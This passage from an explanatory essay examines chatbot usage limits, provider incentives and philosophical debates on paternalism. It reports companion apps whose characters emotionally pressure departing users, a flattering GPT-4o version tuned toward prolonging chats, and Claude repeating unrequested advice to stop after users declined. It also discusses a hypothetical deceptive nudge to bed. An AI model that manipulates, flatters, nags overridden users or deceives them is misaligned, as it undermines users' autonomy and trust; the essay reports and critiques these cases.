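Some providers have lost money on flat fees. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscriptions because people used them much more than it had expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions*, 2025).

Anthropic had a similar problem with agents, programs that keep a model working on a task without a person typing. In April 2026 it stopped customers from running outside agent tools such as OpenClaw on a flat Claude subscription and made them pay by use instead. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that some agents ran day and night, so their users got far more computing than their $20 subscriptions paid for. The people who use the most computing may not be at the keyboard while their agents work.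 Ruth types slowly and stops to read, so her three hours probably cost Anthropic very little by comparison.

Providers mainly control these costs with plan allowances. iNews24's *돈 냈는데 '사용 한도 초과?'* (2026), a Korean guide to the limits on ChatGPT and Claude, explains that a five-hour limit is a fixed amount of computing in each five-hour window, not five hours of use. Long conversations use it up faster because the model has to process the earlier messages again. OpenAI estimates that a window on its $20 Plus plan covers 5 to 45 messages with its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, on tasks that run on the user's own computer, and 250 to 2,000 with the lighter GPT-5.6 Luna.

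OpenAI dropped its five-hour limits in the summer of 2026 and restored them for Plus subscribers on 25 August. They apply to ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer tasks, and to Codex, a coding assistant. According to Gangwar's *Bad news* (2026), the OpenAI manager in charge of both products said the limits would help the company manage its computing power. He also said that casual and new users often used up a week's allowance by accident, and that shorter windows would help them spread it out. Customers on the more expensive Pro plans kept only a weekly limit for the time being.

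These limits wouldn't stop Ruth from discussing her sister until dawn. OpenAI is preparing to give ChatGPT and Codex a shared allowance, but ordinary conversations in the fast "Instant" mode won't count towards it, according to TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*.

Claude counts ordinary chats toward its usage limit. But if Ruth's five-hour window began at 10 p.m. and she ran out at 1 a.m., she would get a new allowance at 3 a.m. She could also buy extra credits to continue immediately. Selling those credits suggests that the provider did not intend the limit to protect her sleep.

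Some users complain that allowances draw them back to chatbots. The AI Downside's *'Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments'* (2026), a blog post critical of AI companies, collects comments from programmers on the forum Hacker News. One compares the allowance timers to a "Skinner's box", the cage in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals with scheduled rewards. Another describes saving an allowance for later in the week and being disappointed when an unexpected reset made the saving pointless. People who have paid for an allowance that expires have a reason to use it before it does.

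It is less likely that providers designed the resets to draw users back, because flat-fee customers who use their whole allowance cost them the most. The complaints also come from a few people who mostly use coding tools, and many of them object more to the unpredictability than to any pull to return. A provider could test this by moving the reset time for a randomly chosen group of users and seeing whether their visits shift too.

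### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Companies that run companion apps have a stronger motive to keep their users. They charge for subscriptions and extras, some show adverts, and many of their users eventually leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what such apps do when a user says goodbye.

The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to the farewell from each of six apps and judged by hand whether each reply emotionally pressured the user to stay. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) did. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for wellbeing and belongs to a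 public benefit corporation, and none of its replies pressured the user.

PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts, yet Chai had the lowest share of the five, so advertising alone doesn't explain the replies. Nor can we tell from the replies what anyone intended. A character that begs a user to stay may be imitating the romantic fiction in its training data, and the company may not have stopped it. But Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies.

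De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, sent a goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

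| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say before the user goes | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
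| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five hooks kept people longer than the neutral reply. The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times as much engagement, seems to refer to the number of messages. The most effective hook made people stay about six times as long, or 82 extra seconds. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so the effect didn't depend on a long relationship between the user and the companion.

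Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to write more in response to the others. Enjoyment didn't keep them there. In a sample of people who sent at least one more message after a hook, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one who offered to come back after eight in the evening, though the companion had just described grabbing their arm.

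Staying 82 seconds longer would make little difference to a user's sleep. But the experiment tested only one reply from an unfamiliar chatbot, and a companion that remembers months of conversation could try a new way to keep the user talking after every goodbye. The participants also didn't have to get up for a morning shift, so we can't tell from the experiment how often such a reply leads to another hour of chat.

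The extra time is also worth very little to the company. Using the invented figures for a free service with adverts, 82 seconds brings in about 0.16 cents. If a user is worth $10 over the years, the hook loses money once it drives away more than about one user in 6,000 each time it is used. Guilt and coercion could easily do that, judging by how many people said they would quit. But the "one more thing" reply kept people longest without making them any keener to quit, so a company that cared only about money would choose it, and its users might never complain.

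The rule in California's SB 1119 against discouraging children from taking breaks should make such replies risky for companies whose users are children. SB 1119 gives adults no equivalent protection.

### OpenAI's growth targets

When OpenAI introduced break prompts in August 2025, it said it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people have done what they came for. It added that it does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and that it hopes satisfied users will subscribe long term. By this account, OpenAI's financial interest is in continued subscriptions rather than extra hours of use.

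New York Times reporting fits this description, though it is less flattering to OpenAI. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025, when OpenAI was choosing between several new versions of GPT-4o.

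In a trial, users preferred the answers from one version of ChatGPT and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version flattered people and was too inclined to prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, but users complained at once and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. Training can therefore produce a chatbot that tries to prolong conversations even if nobody sets a target for longer sessions.

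In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. He wrote that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. According to a linked memo, the goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A company could meet that goal with shorter conversations. In a count of daily users, the student's forty questions are a single visit, and Ruth's three hours count the same as her twenty minutes on the email. But a provider that cares about daily return wants people to form a daily habit. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, self-described dependent users differed from others in how often they opened a chatbot, not in how long they stayed. A promise not to maximise time therefore doesn't cover how often people open a chatbot, which may matter more for dependence.

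OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested break prompts months before the company introduced them. The idea came out of the 28-day experiment that OpenAI and MIT published in March 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and lacked rigor. The idea lapsed until reports emerged of severe harm to some users. The doubts about the study were partly fair, since it couldn't show that long use caused harm, and none of this proves that anyone rejected break prompts to protect revenue. But OpenAI apparently required more evidence for a simple break prompt than it did a month later for a more flattering chatbot.

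### Which chatbots carry adverts?

ChatGPT had no adverts when OpenAI first promised not to make time spent a goal. In January 2026 the company announced that it would test adverts for adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month, but not on more expensive plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes adverts below an answer when a product is relevant to the conversation. It rules out adverts for users who say they are under 18 or who OpenAI predicts are under 18, and it repeats that the company does "not optimize for time spent".

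The business has grown fast since then. By the end of August, adverts were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, they had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so advertising income of $1 billion a year was less than a dollar per user, compared with the $240 a year that a Plus subscriber pays. Income per user varies widely because many users never see an advert, but the average suggests that adverts have so far given OpenAI only a weak reason to keep anyone up late. Ruth's late-night use may bring in even less than the average. OpenAI said in January that adverts couldn't appear near sensitive topics such as mental health, and few companies want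 to advertise beside a conversation about a family quarrel. Without the 15 cents of advertising income, the gain of 7 cents in the invented example becomes a loss of 8 cents.

Critics worry that OpenAI won't keep to its advertising principles. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the adverts, expects the first ones to follow the principles but fears that later ones won't, because the company is building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. She points to Facebook, which made strong promises about privacy and then weakened them. CIPPIC, a Canadian clinic for internet law and policy, observes that OpenAI's principles describe its present approach but don't commit the company to it.

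CIPPIC also mentions that users on OpenAI's free plan can refuse adverts if they accept fewer free messages a day. OpenAI evidently wants free users either to see adverts or to use less computing. Someone who wanted to chat less could use the lower allowance as a crude limit, though it would block useful questions as readily as others.

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of adverts. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even adverts kept apart from the answers would give the company a reason to get people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. That is a good argument, but Anthropic still has a financial interest in frequent use, because it earns its money from businesses and subscribers, and subscribers who return often are more likely to renew. The promise could also be reversed, since Anthropic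 says it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision.

### Does Reflect help people use Claude less?

Some critics think Anthropic benefits from its Reflect page, even though the page's usage figures and optional reminders appear to work against the company's interest. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* summarises an argument by the news site TechCrunch that Reflect is "quietly selling you on AI". A page listing everything Claude has done for someone makes Claude look indispensable. Reflect also suggests that people keep ongoing work in Projects, where Claude remembers the background, which makes it harder to switch to another company's chatbot.

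One feature of Anthropic's Reflect seems to support the critics. It prompts people to name something they want to keep doing themselves, even if Claude could do it faster, and then offers them a conversation with Claude about their answer.

In Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, Anthropic's Ryn Linthicum said the company wanted people to meet their goals more efficiently and "hopefully get off of Claude", without encouraging them to spend more time on it. Anthropic hadn't tracked users' total time because the product team "didn't want to maximize" it, but the company plans to show users the figure.

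Not tracking how long people chat removes one temptation to increase that time, but it also means that Anthropic couldn't see whether some people were chatting for seven hours a night. A company concerned about overuse would want to know that.

Both accounts of Reflect can be true, because a flat-fee provider does best when customers use less computing and still renew. Engadget's reporter followed a suggestion to have Claude always list its sources and found the result helpful. If that saves the reporter an hour of checking each week, Anthropic probably keeps a customer and neither seems to lose. But for someone who worries about losing the ability to work without Claude, Reflect could shorten sessions while increasing that person's reliance on it. A randomised trial like the one suggested earlier for break reminders could test this if it also asked people how well they think they could manage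 without Claude.

### How could the conflict be reduced?

A company that runs its own limits can also loosen them. When Instagram introduced a daily limit in 2018, people could set an alert for as little as 10 minutes. In February 2022 it removed the 10- and 15-minute options, leaving a minimum of 30 minutes, as Vanian reported in *Instagram just made it harder to limit your time on the app* (2022). 9to5Mac noticed that the new menu also put the longest options first, starting at three hours. In the bet365 trial, a menu with high amounts led gamblers to set looser limits, so the order may well have mattered. Instagram kept a separate reminder to take a break and, like TikTok, could still tell the public that it offered a daily limit.

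Outside audits would make such changes harder to hide. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* suggests that regulators require regular independent audits of AI advertising systems, and that companies keep the staff who optimise adverts strictly apart from those who train the model to behave well. That would be useful, but OpenAI released its flattering update nine months before it announced any adverts, so auditors would also need to see which versions of a chatbot a company had tested and which measure it had used to choose between them. Hitzig goes further and wants independent bodies with real power over how companies use people's data. She also suggests that income from business customers could pay for free users, which would remove advertising from the provider's gains and losses altogether.

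Companies could publish usage figures without waiting for an auditor. Total hours spent with a chatbot would be a poor measure, because improving it can raise or lower them. More useful figures would be how many people are still chatting after three hours or past midnight, how many return within minutes of a break prompt, and how these numbers change when the company changes the model. Regulators would have to set the definitions, or each provider would choose the ones that suited it, as some British gambling operators did with "deposit limits".

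The conflict would be smaller still if someone other than the provider ran the limit. A phone's operating system can add up the minutes spent in every chatbot app, so Ruth couldn't get around the limit by opening a second one, and no chatbot provider could quietly raise the minimum. But the phone's maker has its own interests. Google makes both Android and the chatbot Gemini, and Apple takes a commission on many subscriptions bought through its App Store. A limit on the phone also wouldn't cover a laptop.

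Providers could help with that last problem. If Ruth set her quiet hours once on her phone, ChatGPT and Claude could both apply them wherever she logged in, and neither provider could change them without her. The phone would have to send the providers only the start and end times.

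## Is it paternalistic to limit an adult's use?

If Ruth sets quiet hours on her phone from eleven and every provider applies them, the providers are following her instructions. A law that closed every chatbot at eleven would also stop her then, whether or not she agreed. Many people would object to that law even if it left her better off, and philosophers have long argued about whether such objections are right.

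### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin says that one party treats another paternalistically if it interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy (their ability to make their own decisions about their life), without their consent, and only because it believes they will be better off.

By this definition, many limits on chatbots aren't paternalistic. A plan allowance exists to control costs, and Microsoft capped Bing conversations in 2023 because long ones made the chatbot misbehave, so neither meets the third condition. Ruth's own quiet hours don't meet the second.

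Interference is harder to define. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. This doesn't seem to restrict the child's liberty, because the child had no legal claim to the money. A provider that closed its chatbot at eleven could likewise argue that nobody has a claim to its service at night, just as nobody can insist that a shop stay open. That argument is weaker if Ruth has paid for the month, and a government that closed every chatbot at once couldn't use it.

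Paternalism isn't wrong by definition. Most people accept seat belt laws, which mainly protect the person wearing the belt.

### Mill's principle and its limits

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". One of his reasons was that a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds what they chose desirable, or at least bearable. He did not object to reasoning with people, or even begging them to stop.

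Mill allows some exceptions. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn them and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents them from thinking properly. That last exception doesn't apply to Ruth at midnight, because she can still think about whether to go to bed. If ordinary absorption were enough, it would also justify taking a good novel away from someone reading it.

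Mill is stricter with sellers than with buyers. He opposes limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because this inconveniences everyone when only some people drink too much. But he calls the sellers' interest in promoting excess a "real evil" that justifies restrictions on them. So a follower of Mill could oppose a cap on Ruth's use and still support a ban on companion apps that plead with users to stay.

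Joel Feinberg developed the idea behind the bridge example in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice isn't fully voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism sometimes permits it even when the person chooses freely and knows what they are doing. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind. Arneson reports in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) that Feinberg had already concluded that the state may prevent self-harming conduct only when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when the state must intervene temporarily to find out whether it is.

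(These terms have nothing to do with soft and hard limits. A soft paternalist could lock someone out of a chatbot completely for an hour if that person seemed to be delirious.)

Feinberg argues that the riskier an act is, the more voluntary it has to be before others should leave the person alone. Ruth is tired and subject to present bias, but she knows what time it is and that she will probably have a bad morning. Her choice is probably voluntary enough. But a soft paternalist could justify stepping in when someone plans to stop taking their medication because they believe a chatbot has chosen them for a mission.

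### Thaler and Sunstein's case for nudges

In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that people who oppose all paternalism overlook how often some steering is unavoidable. They give the example of a cafeteria whose customers' choices depend on the order of the food. The manager has to put it in some order. She could choose the one that seems best for the customers, a random one, or the one that will make them as fat as possible, and hardly anyone would recommend the last two.

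Defaults work similarly. At one American company, initial enrolment in a pension plan rose from 49% to 86% when the employer began enrolling new staff automatically and letting them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein call this libertarian paternalism, because it steers people towards what is good for them without removing any option. They later called such measures nudges.

A chatbot's designers can't avoid steering people, because they have to choose whether the screen shows how long a conversation has lasted and whether replies end with a question that invites another message. But they could easily leave out break prompts and delays, so these need a separate justification.

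Thaler and Sunstein give the example of a cafeteria that moves its desserts to another part of the room. In standard economics, this only makes dessert eaters worse off, since they have to walk further. But some diners would welcome the move because they would eat a dessert that was in front of them but wouldn't get up to fetch one. The proposed ten-minute wait before Claude's "Continue" button works would help Ruth in the same way.

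If a provider can't measure what makes people better off, Thaler and Sunstein suggest picking the default most people would choose, making everyone choose, or picking the default the fewest people reject. For chatbots, asking every user to choose a limit seems safest. Nobody knows what limit most users would choose, and people may keep a default because they never got round to changing it, so a low rejection rate may not mean they approve of it.

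Dworkin discusses the worry that some nudges work without people noticing, or rely on people's tendency to stick with the default. He cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew why it was there. Providers may therefore be able to explain why a limit is on without making it much less effective.

### Conly's case for compulsion

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that nudges give us "the worst of both worlds" because they manipulate people, which is hardly respectful, and still leave them free to make the mistake.

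Conly's own argument starts with a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and who doesn't believe your warning. You would grab his arm, and this would help him get what he wants, since he doesn't want to be poisoned. Conly thinks many everyday choices are like this. Most smokers probably wish they didn't smoke, and they already know the dangers, so more information won't help much. She argues that preventing people's predictable errors shows them more respect than leaving them to suffer the consequences.

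Conly doubts that Feinberg can clearly separate voluntary choices from involuntary ones, because people are informed and clear-headed to different degrees and there is no point at which a choice becomes voluntary. She also sees no clear difference between making cigarettes unaffordable and banning them. She would decide each case by weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

This doesn't commit her to banning everything that is bad for people. She sets four tests for a compulsory measure, and New York City's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants passes them easily. The ban protects people's hearts and cut the share of restaurants using these fats from 50% to under 2%, and nobody misses the taste. An earlier education campaign had failed.

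A cap on all adults' chatbot use would do much worse:

- **It must prevent something that works against people's own long-term aims.** Heavy use does that for some people, but a programmer may need a chatbot all day to do what she wants to do.
- **It must achieve its final goal.** Conly warns against a ban on cupcakes that leads people to eat layer cake. If Ruth watched videos until one instead of chatting, the cap would have reduced her chatbot use without getting her any sleep.
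- **Its benefits must exceed its costs, including psychological ones.** Nobody has shown this for chatbots, and many people would miss them far more than trans fats.
- **It must be the most efficient measure available.** Providers have barely tried letting adults set firm limits for themselves.

So even the best-known defender of compulsion gives little support to a general cap today. But she is right that people may sometimes prefer a ban to gentler measures that constantly hector them. Wellspent's users, for example, received about 80 reminders a day and might have preferred a ban.

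Conly's comparison to antifreeze also has a problem. The man who drinks it gets nothing he wanted, whereas Ruth gets a conversation she values and loses sleep she also values. To say she has made an error, someone has to decide how much sleep the conversation is worth. Conly wants to use people's own values, but a government that sets one cap for everyone can't account for how each person weighs those values against each other.

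### Sugden's doubts about "true" preferences

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), Sugden asks which of a person's judgements they mean, and finds two answers in *Nudge*.

One way to define a person's true preference is as what they would choose with complete information, full attention, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, test this idea with an imaginary cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes cake if cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if fruit is. They then imagine a Joe who never makes an error and knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much healthier the fruit is. No rule of reasoning determines how he should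 trade pleasure against health, so he might still take whichever is at the front. If so, Joe has no hidden preference that the cafeteria manager could satisfy by rearranging the counter.

They also describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The hour affected their choices, but we can't tell from this which hour produced the better ones. Similarly, Ruth's change of mind between noon and midnight doesn't prove that she was right at noon.

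The other, more modest answer in *Nudge* is that some people know they are giving in to temptation even as they do it. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts that his dinner guests couldn't stop eating, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that those guests wanted the help, but he suspects that most people don't see their habits this way. Someone who often eats cake despite resolving not to might say that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. If so, a planner can't claim to be serving her own judgement.

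In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) replied with an informal survey of about 200 people, 70% of whom agreed that they had a self-control issue. That isn't strong evidence against Sugden, because the question began with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue. The question also covered everything from food to savings, so someone who agreed because they overeat may be happy with how much they use a chatbot.

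Sugden and Sunstein disagree less than this exchange suggests. Sugden argues only that supporters of nudges should admit to being paternalists, and Sunstein says he already does. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, defends nudges but rejects the idea that people have a stable ranking of options for a planner to uncover. All three could accept a limit for Ruth, because she has said every lunchtime that she wants to stop at eleven.

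### Ulysses contracts

Homer's Odysseus, whom the Romans called Ulysses, wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. He blocked his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast, and told them to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain how people can act rationally when they expect to be irrational later. A Ulysses contract is a commitment device in which you ask someone else to hold you to your decision even if you change your mind.

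The economist Thomas Schelling collected real examples, including a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their addiction. A doctor, for instance, might address it to the medical licensing board. The clinic would mail the letter if the patient failed a random drug test.

Enforcing a Ulysses contract may still be paternalistic, even though the person consented to it. At midnight Ruth no longer consents, and the provider has to obey one of her instructions and ignore the other. Schelling raised the same problem about a woman who asks her doctor not to give her an anaesthetic during childbirth even if she later demands one. A small study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski (1984) found that before labour, women tended to want to avoid anaesthesia. They changed their minds during labour and had changed back a month later. The pain may have clouded their judgement,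 or they may have known how much it hurt only while they were in labour.

Whether Ruth's noon instruction should prevail over what she wants at midnight is better judged by which desire she endorses on reflection than by which came first, since people often improve on their first decision. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt points out that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, while a willing addict is content to have it. If Ruth is typing at midnight and wishing she could stop, a limit supports the desire she endorses. If she is glad to be up talking about her sister, the limit works against that desire.

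By this account, the noon plan has authority only if Ruth endorses it on reflection, and she may not have reflected when she made it. She might have set the limit because an article about screen time made her feel guilty. Gary Watson raised a deeper difficulty in *Free Agency* (1975). A desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should count for more. Frankfurt's answer still seems useful in ordinary cases, since most of us can tell changing our minds from giving in.

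The later self may also have learned something. By half past eleven, Ruth's sister might have written back, or Ruth might have understood what the old quarrel was about. A reasonable test is whether she would have made an exception at noon if she had known what she knows now. She would have made one for a sister in hospital, but not for an enjoyable conversation, because she already expected to enjoy it. However, she has to apply the test herself at half past eleven, when she is likely to be lenient.

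#### Delays and expiry dates

A delay avoids part of this problem because nobody has to judge Ruth's reasons. If she has to wait ten minutes, and that is long enough for the chat to stop counting as immediate, she makes the same calculation as at noon, 0.6 × (6 − 8) = −1.2, and goes to bed. If her sister is in hospital and the chat is worth 10 instead of 6, she gets 0.6 × (10 − 8) = +1.2 and waits. The delay lets her weigh things at midnight as she did at noon, without her earlier decision overruling her. It is uncertain how long the wait must be. If "now" means the whole evening to Ruth, ten minutes will annoy her without changing her decision.

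A delay can be longer, as with Phone Dashboard's next-day rule, if the user wants to cancel the limit for good.

Long limits should also expire. Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all later use of it. He adds that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from any agreement that doesn't involve money. A user gives up a great deal of freedom by agreeing to a permanent block, but very little if the block ends at seven in the morning.

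People can set limits impulsively. Someone disgusted with herself at three in the morning might block every chatbot for a year, then realize at nine that she needs one for work. A provider could therefore let short limits start at once and ask people to confirm long ones the next day.

#### The comparison with psychiatric advance directives

Psychiatry has more experience with questions of paternalism than any technology company. People with a mental illness can write advance directives while they are well, and some use them to tell doctors to go ahead with treatment even if the patient later refuses it. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel et al., 2021) analysed answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain, and 82% supported such directives. Most supporters said this was because their thinking becomes distorted when they are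 ill.

Ruth can't give that reason. A directive overrides a patient's refusal because the patient has lost the capacity to decide, which clinicians have to assess. Ruth is only tired, and a competent patient can normally change their mind, so her noon instruction has less authority than a directive. But following it also has much milder consequences, because a directive can lead to weeks in hospital and unwanted drugs, whereas her limit only interrupts a conversation that she can resume at breakfast.

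Directives also show how much help people need to make arrangements they want. In a trial by Swanson and colleagues (2006), *Facilitated Psychiatric Advance Directives*, 61% of patients offered a session with a trained helper completed a directive or named someone to decide for them, while only 3% of the comparison group did.

### Five limits put to the test

The table applies Dworkin's conditions to five limits, assuming that the only reason for each is the user's own good.

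| Limit | Does it interfere with the user? | Does the user consent? | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the user asked for | Hardly | Yes, beforehand | No |
| Unrequested break prompt | Hardly, if one tap dismisses it | No | Barely |
| Model-initiated advice | Only if the model nags, misleads or withholds help | Only if the user asked for it | Sometimes |
| Default limit | More if it is slow to change | Not at first | Mildly, or strongly if it is slow to change |
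| Hard cap for all adults | Yes | Some users would | Yes, for everyone else |

None of these philosophers would object to a reminder that the user asked for. Respect for autonomy may even require providers to offer more. With Anthropic's "Continue" button, Ruth can change her mind, but she can't set a firmer limit, which she might prefer. A provider that offered both options would give her more control over her life.

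**An unrequested break prompt** is close to the warning labels that Mill recommended for poisons. He reasoned that any buyer would want to know that something is poisonous. So a prompt is easiest to defend when it tells people a fact they may have missed, such as "You've been chatting for three hours". Asking whether this is a good time for a break adds an opinion. The interruption is trivial for Ruth, but it would soon irritate a programmer who sees it every working day, and the programmer should be able to switch it off.

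**Model-initiated advice** is a kind of persuasion, which Mill welcomed. One remark about the hour leaves Ruth free to carry on. If the model repeats it after she has said no, as Claude did with some users, she has to argue for a service she has paid for. Repeating it is also hard to reconcile with developers' own guidance that models should respect people's choices. It would be worse for the model to deceive her, for example by saying it had no more ideas about the quarrel so that she would go to bed. Dworkin treats such paternalistic lies as wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, and an earlier night hardly seems enough. Guilt and emotional pressure are also unacceptable, even when they are used to make people leave rather than stay.

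Advice can also rest on a standard that the user doesn't share. A blind man might use a chatbot all day to read his post, check labels and describe photographs from his family. If it suggested that he was relying on it too much, he would rightly be offended, because that is how he reads. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes between judging people by a standard within their own outlook and by one from outside it. A reminder of Ruth's plan judges her by her own standard, while a general warning against relying on machines judges the blind man by one from outside his outlook.

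**A default limit** is the hardest of the five to judge. Sunstein describes a woman who is happy with whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, cheap or expensive. Chatbot users might be equally content with or without a one-hour default limit, so a provider couldn't use their satisfaction to justify either choice. It would need evidence about their sleep, work or relationships.

If a default limit is slow enough to remove that it has much effect, it also restrains people who never asked for it. A provider could reduce this problem by letting everyone decline the limit immediately when they sign up, and applying a delay only to people who accept it and later want to loosen it. The programmer and the blind man would then decline once and not be asked again.

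**A hard cap for all adults** has almost no support from these theories. Mill and Feinberg would reject it because most of the people it stops are acting voluntarily, and Thaler and Sunstein would reject it because it removes the choice. Conly's tests don't support it on present evidence. A defender might call the cap a Ulysses contract for society as a whole, since voters can agree to restrain themselves later. But Elster warned in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that apparent self-binding in politics is often a way of binding other people, as Ruth's majority would bind the programmer here.

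Exemptions for work and disability would help less than they seem to. Ruth could get around the limit by saying that she was working, while the blind man would have to tell a company about his disability, and perhaps prove it, to go on reading his post in the evening. Mill made a similar objection to requiring a medical certificate for every purchase of poison, which he said would make legitimate purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible.

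A temporary stop for one person who seems delusional is easier to defend, because soft paternalism allows it. In practice, though, a detector like the one in the earlier example would mostly lock out people who are not delusional.

### Why the argument changes for minors

Mill meant his principle only for adults. He thought society must protect children from their own actions as well as from other people. As Dworkin explains, the burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to interfere if the person is a competent adult, and on whoever objects to interfering if the person is a child.

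Limits on a child's use are easier to justify than limits on an adult's, partly because a child's choice is weaker evidence of what is good for the child. A fourteen-year-old who would rather talk to a companion character than to her classmates may not know what she is missing. Feinberg also argues in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults should protect the options that children will want when they are old enough to choose for themselves. If she drops all her friends at fourteen, she may find it hard to make new ones at eighteen. Parents also already set bedtimes, so limiting chatbot use at night adds little to their authority.

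These reasons weaken as children grow up. Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries and found that calm reasoning reaches adult levels at around 16, while self-restraint in tempting or emotional situations matures later. So a sixteen-year-old may plan as well as Ruth at noon but be worse at keeping to the plan at night. That is a good argument for letting teenagers set firm limits for themselves instead of leaving the choice entirely to their parents.

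A limit on a child's use still has to do some good. China's stricter gaming rules apparently reduced children's time online without improving their grades or health. Limits can also do harm that parents don't see. A gay teenager who can't talk to his parents about his sexuality may rely on a chatbot for answers, and he would find it hard to ask them for another hour with it.

Conly believes that people get better at making good decisions when others guide them. That seems right for children, but only if adults gradually let them practice deciding for themselves. A family could allow an hour a day at fourteen, raise the limit each year, and let a seventeen-year-old choose her own. Under California's SB 1119, a child whose parents never change the settings will have two hours a day until she turns eighteen and then no limit.

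## Who should carry the responsibility?

When that teenager turns eighteen, her parents and the state stop limiting her chatbot use, and most people would say she is now responsible for it herself. That could mean several things.

*Hart on Responsibility* discusses a story about a drunken sea captain that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to separate the meanings of "responsibility". The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning he had a duty to protect them. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he caused it. He blamed the winter storms, which can be responsible in that sense too. A court held him responsible for the deaths, meaning he was legally liable for them. Hart also used the word for a person's capacity to understand and control their actions, which is why children and people with delusions need separate treatment.

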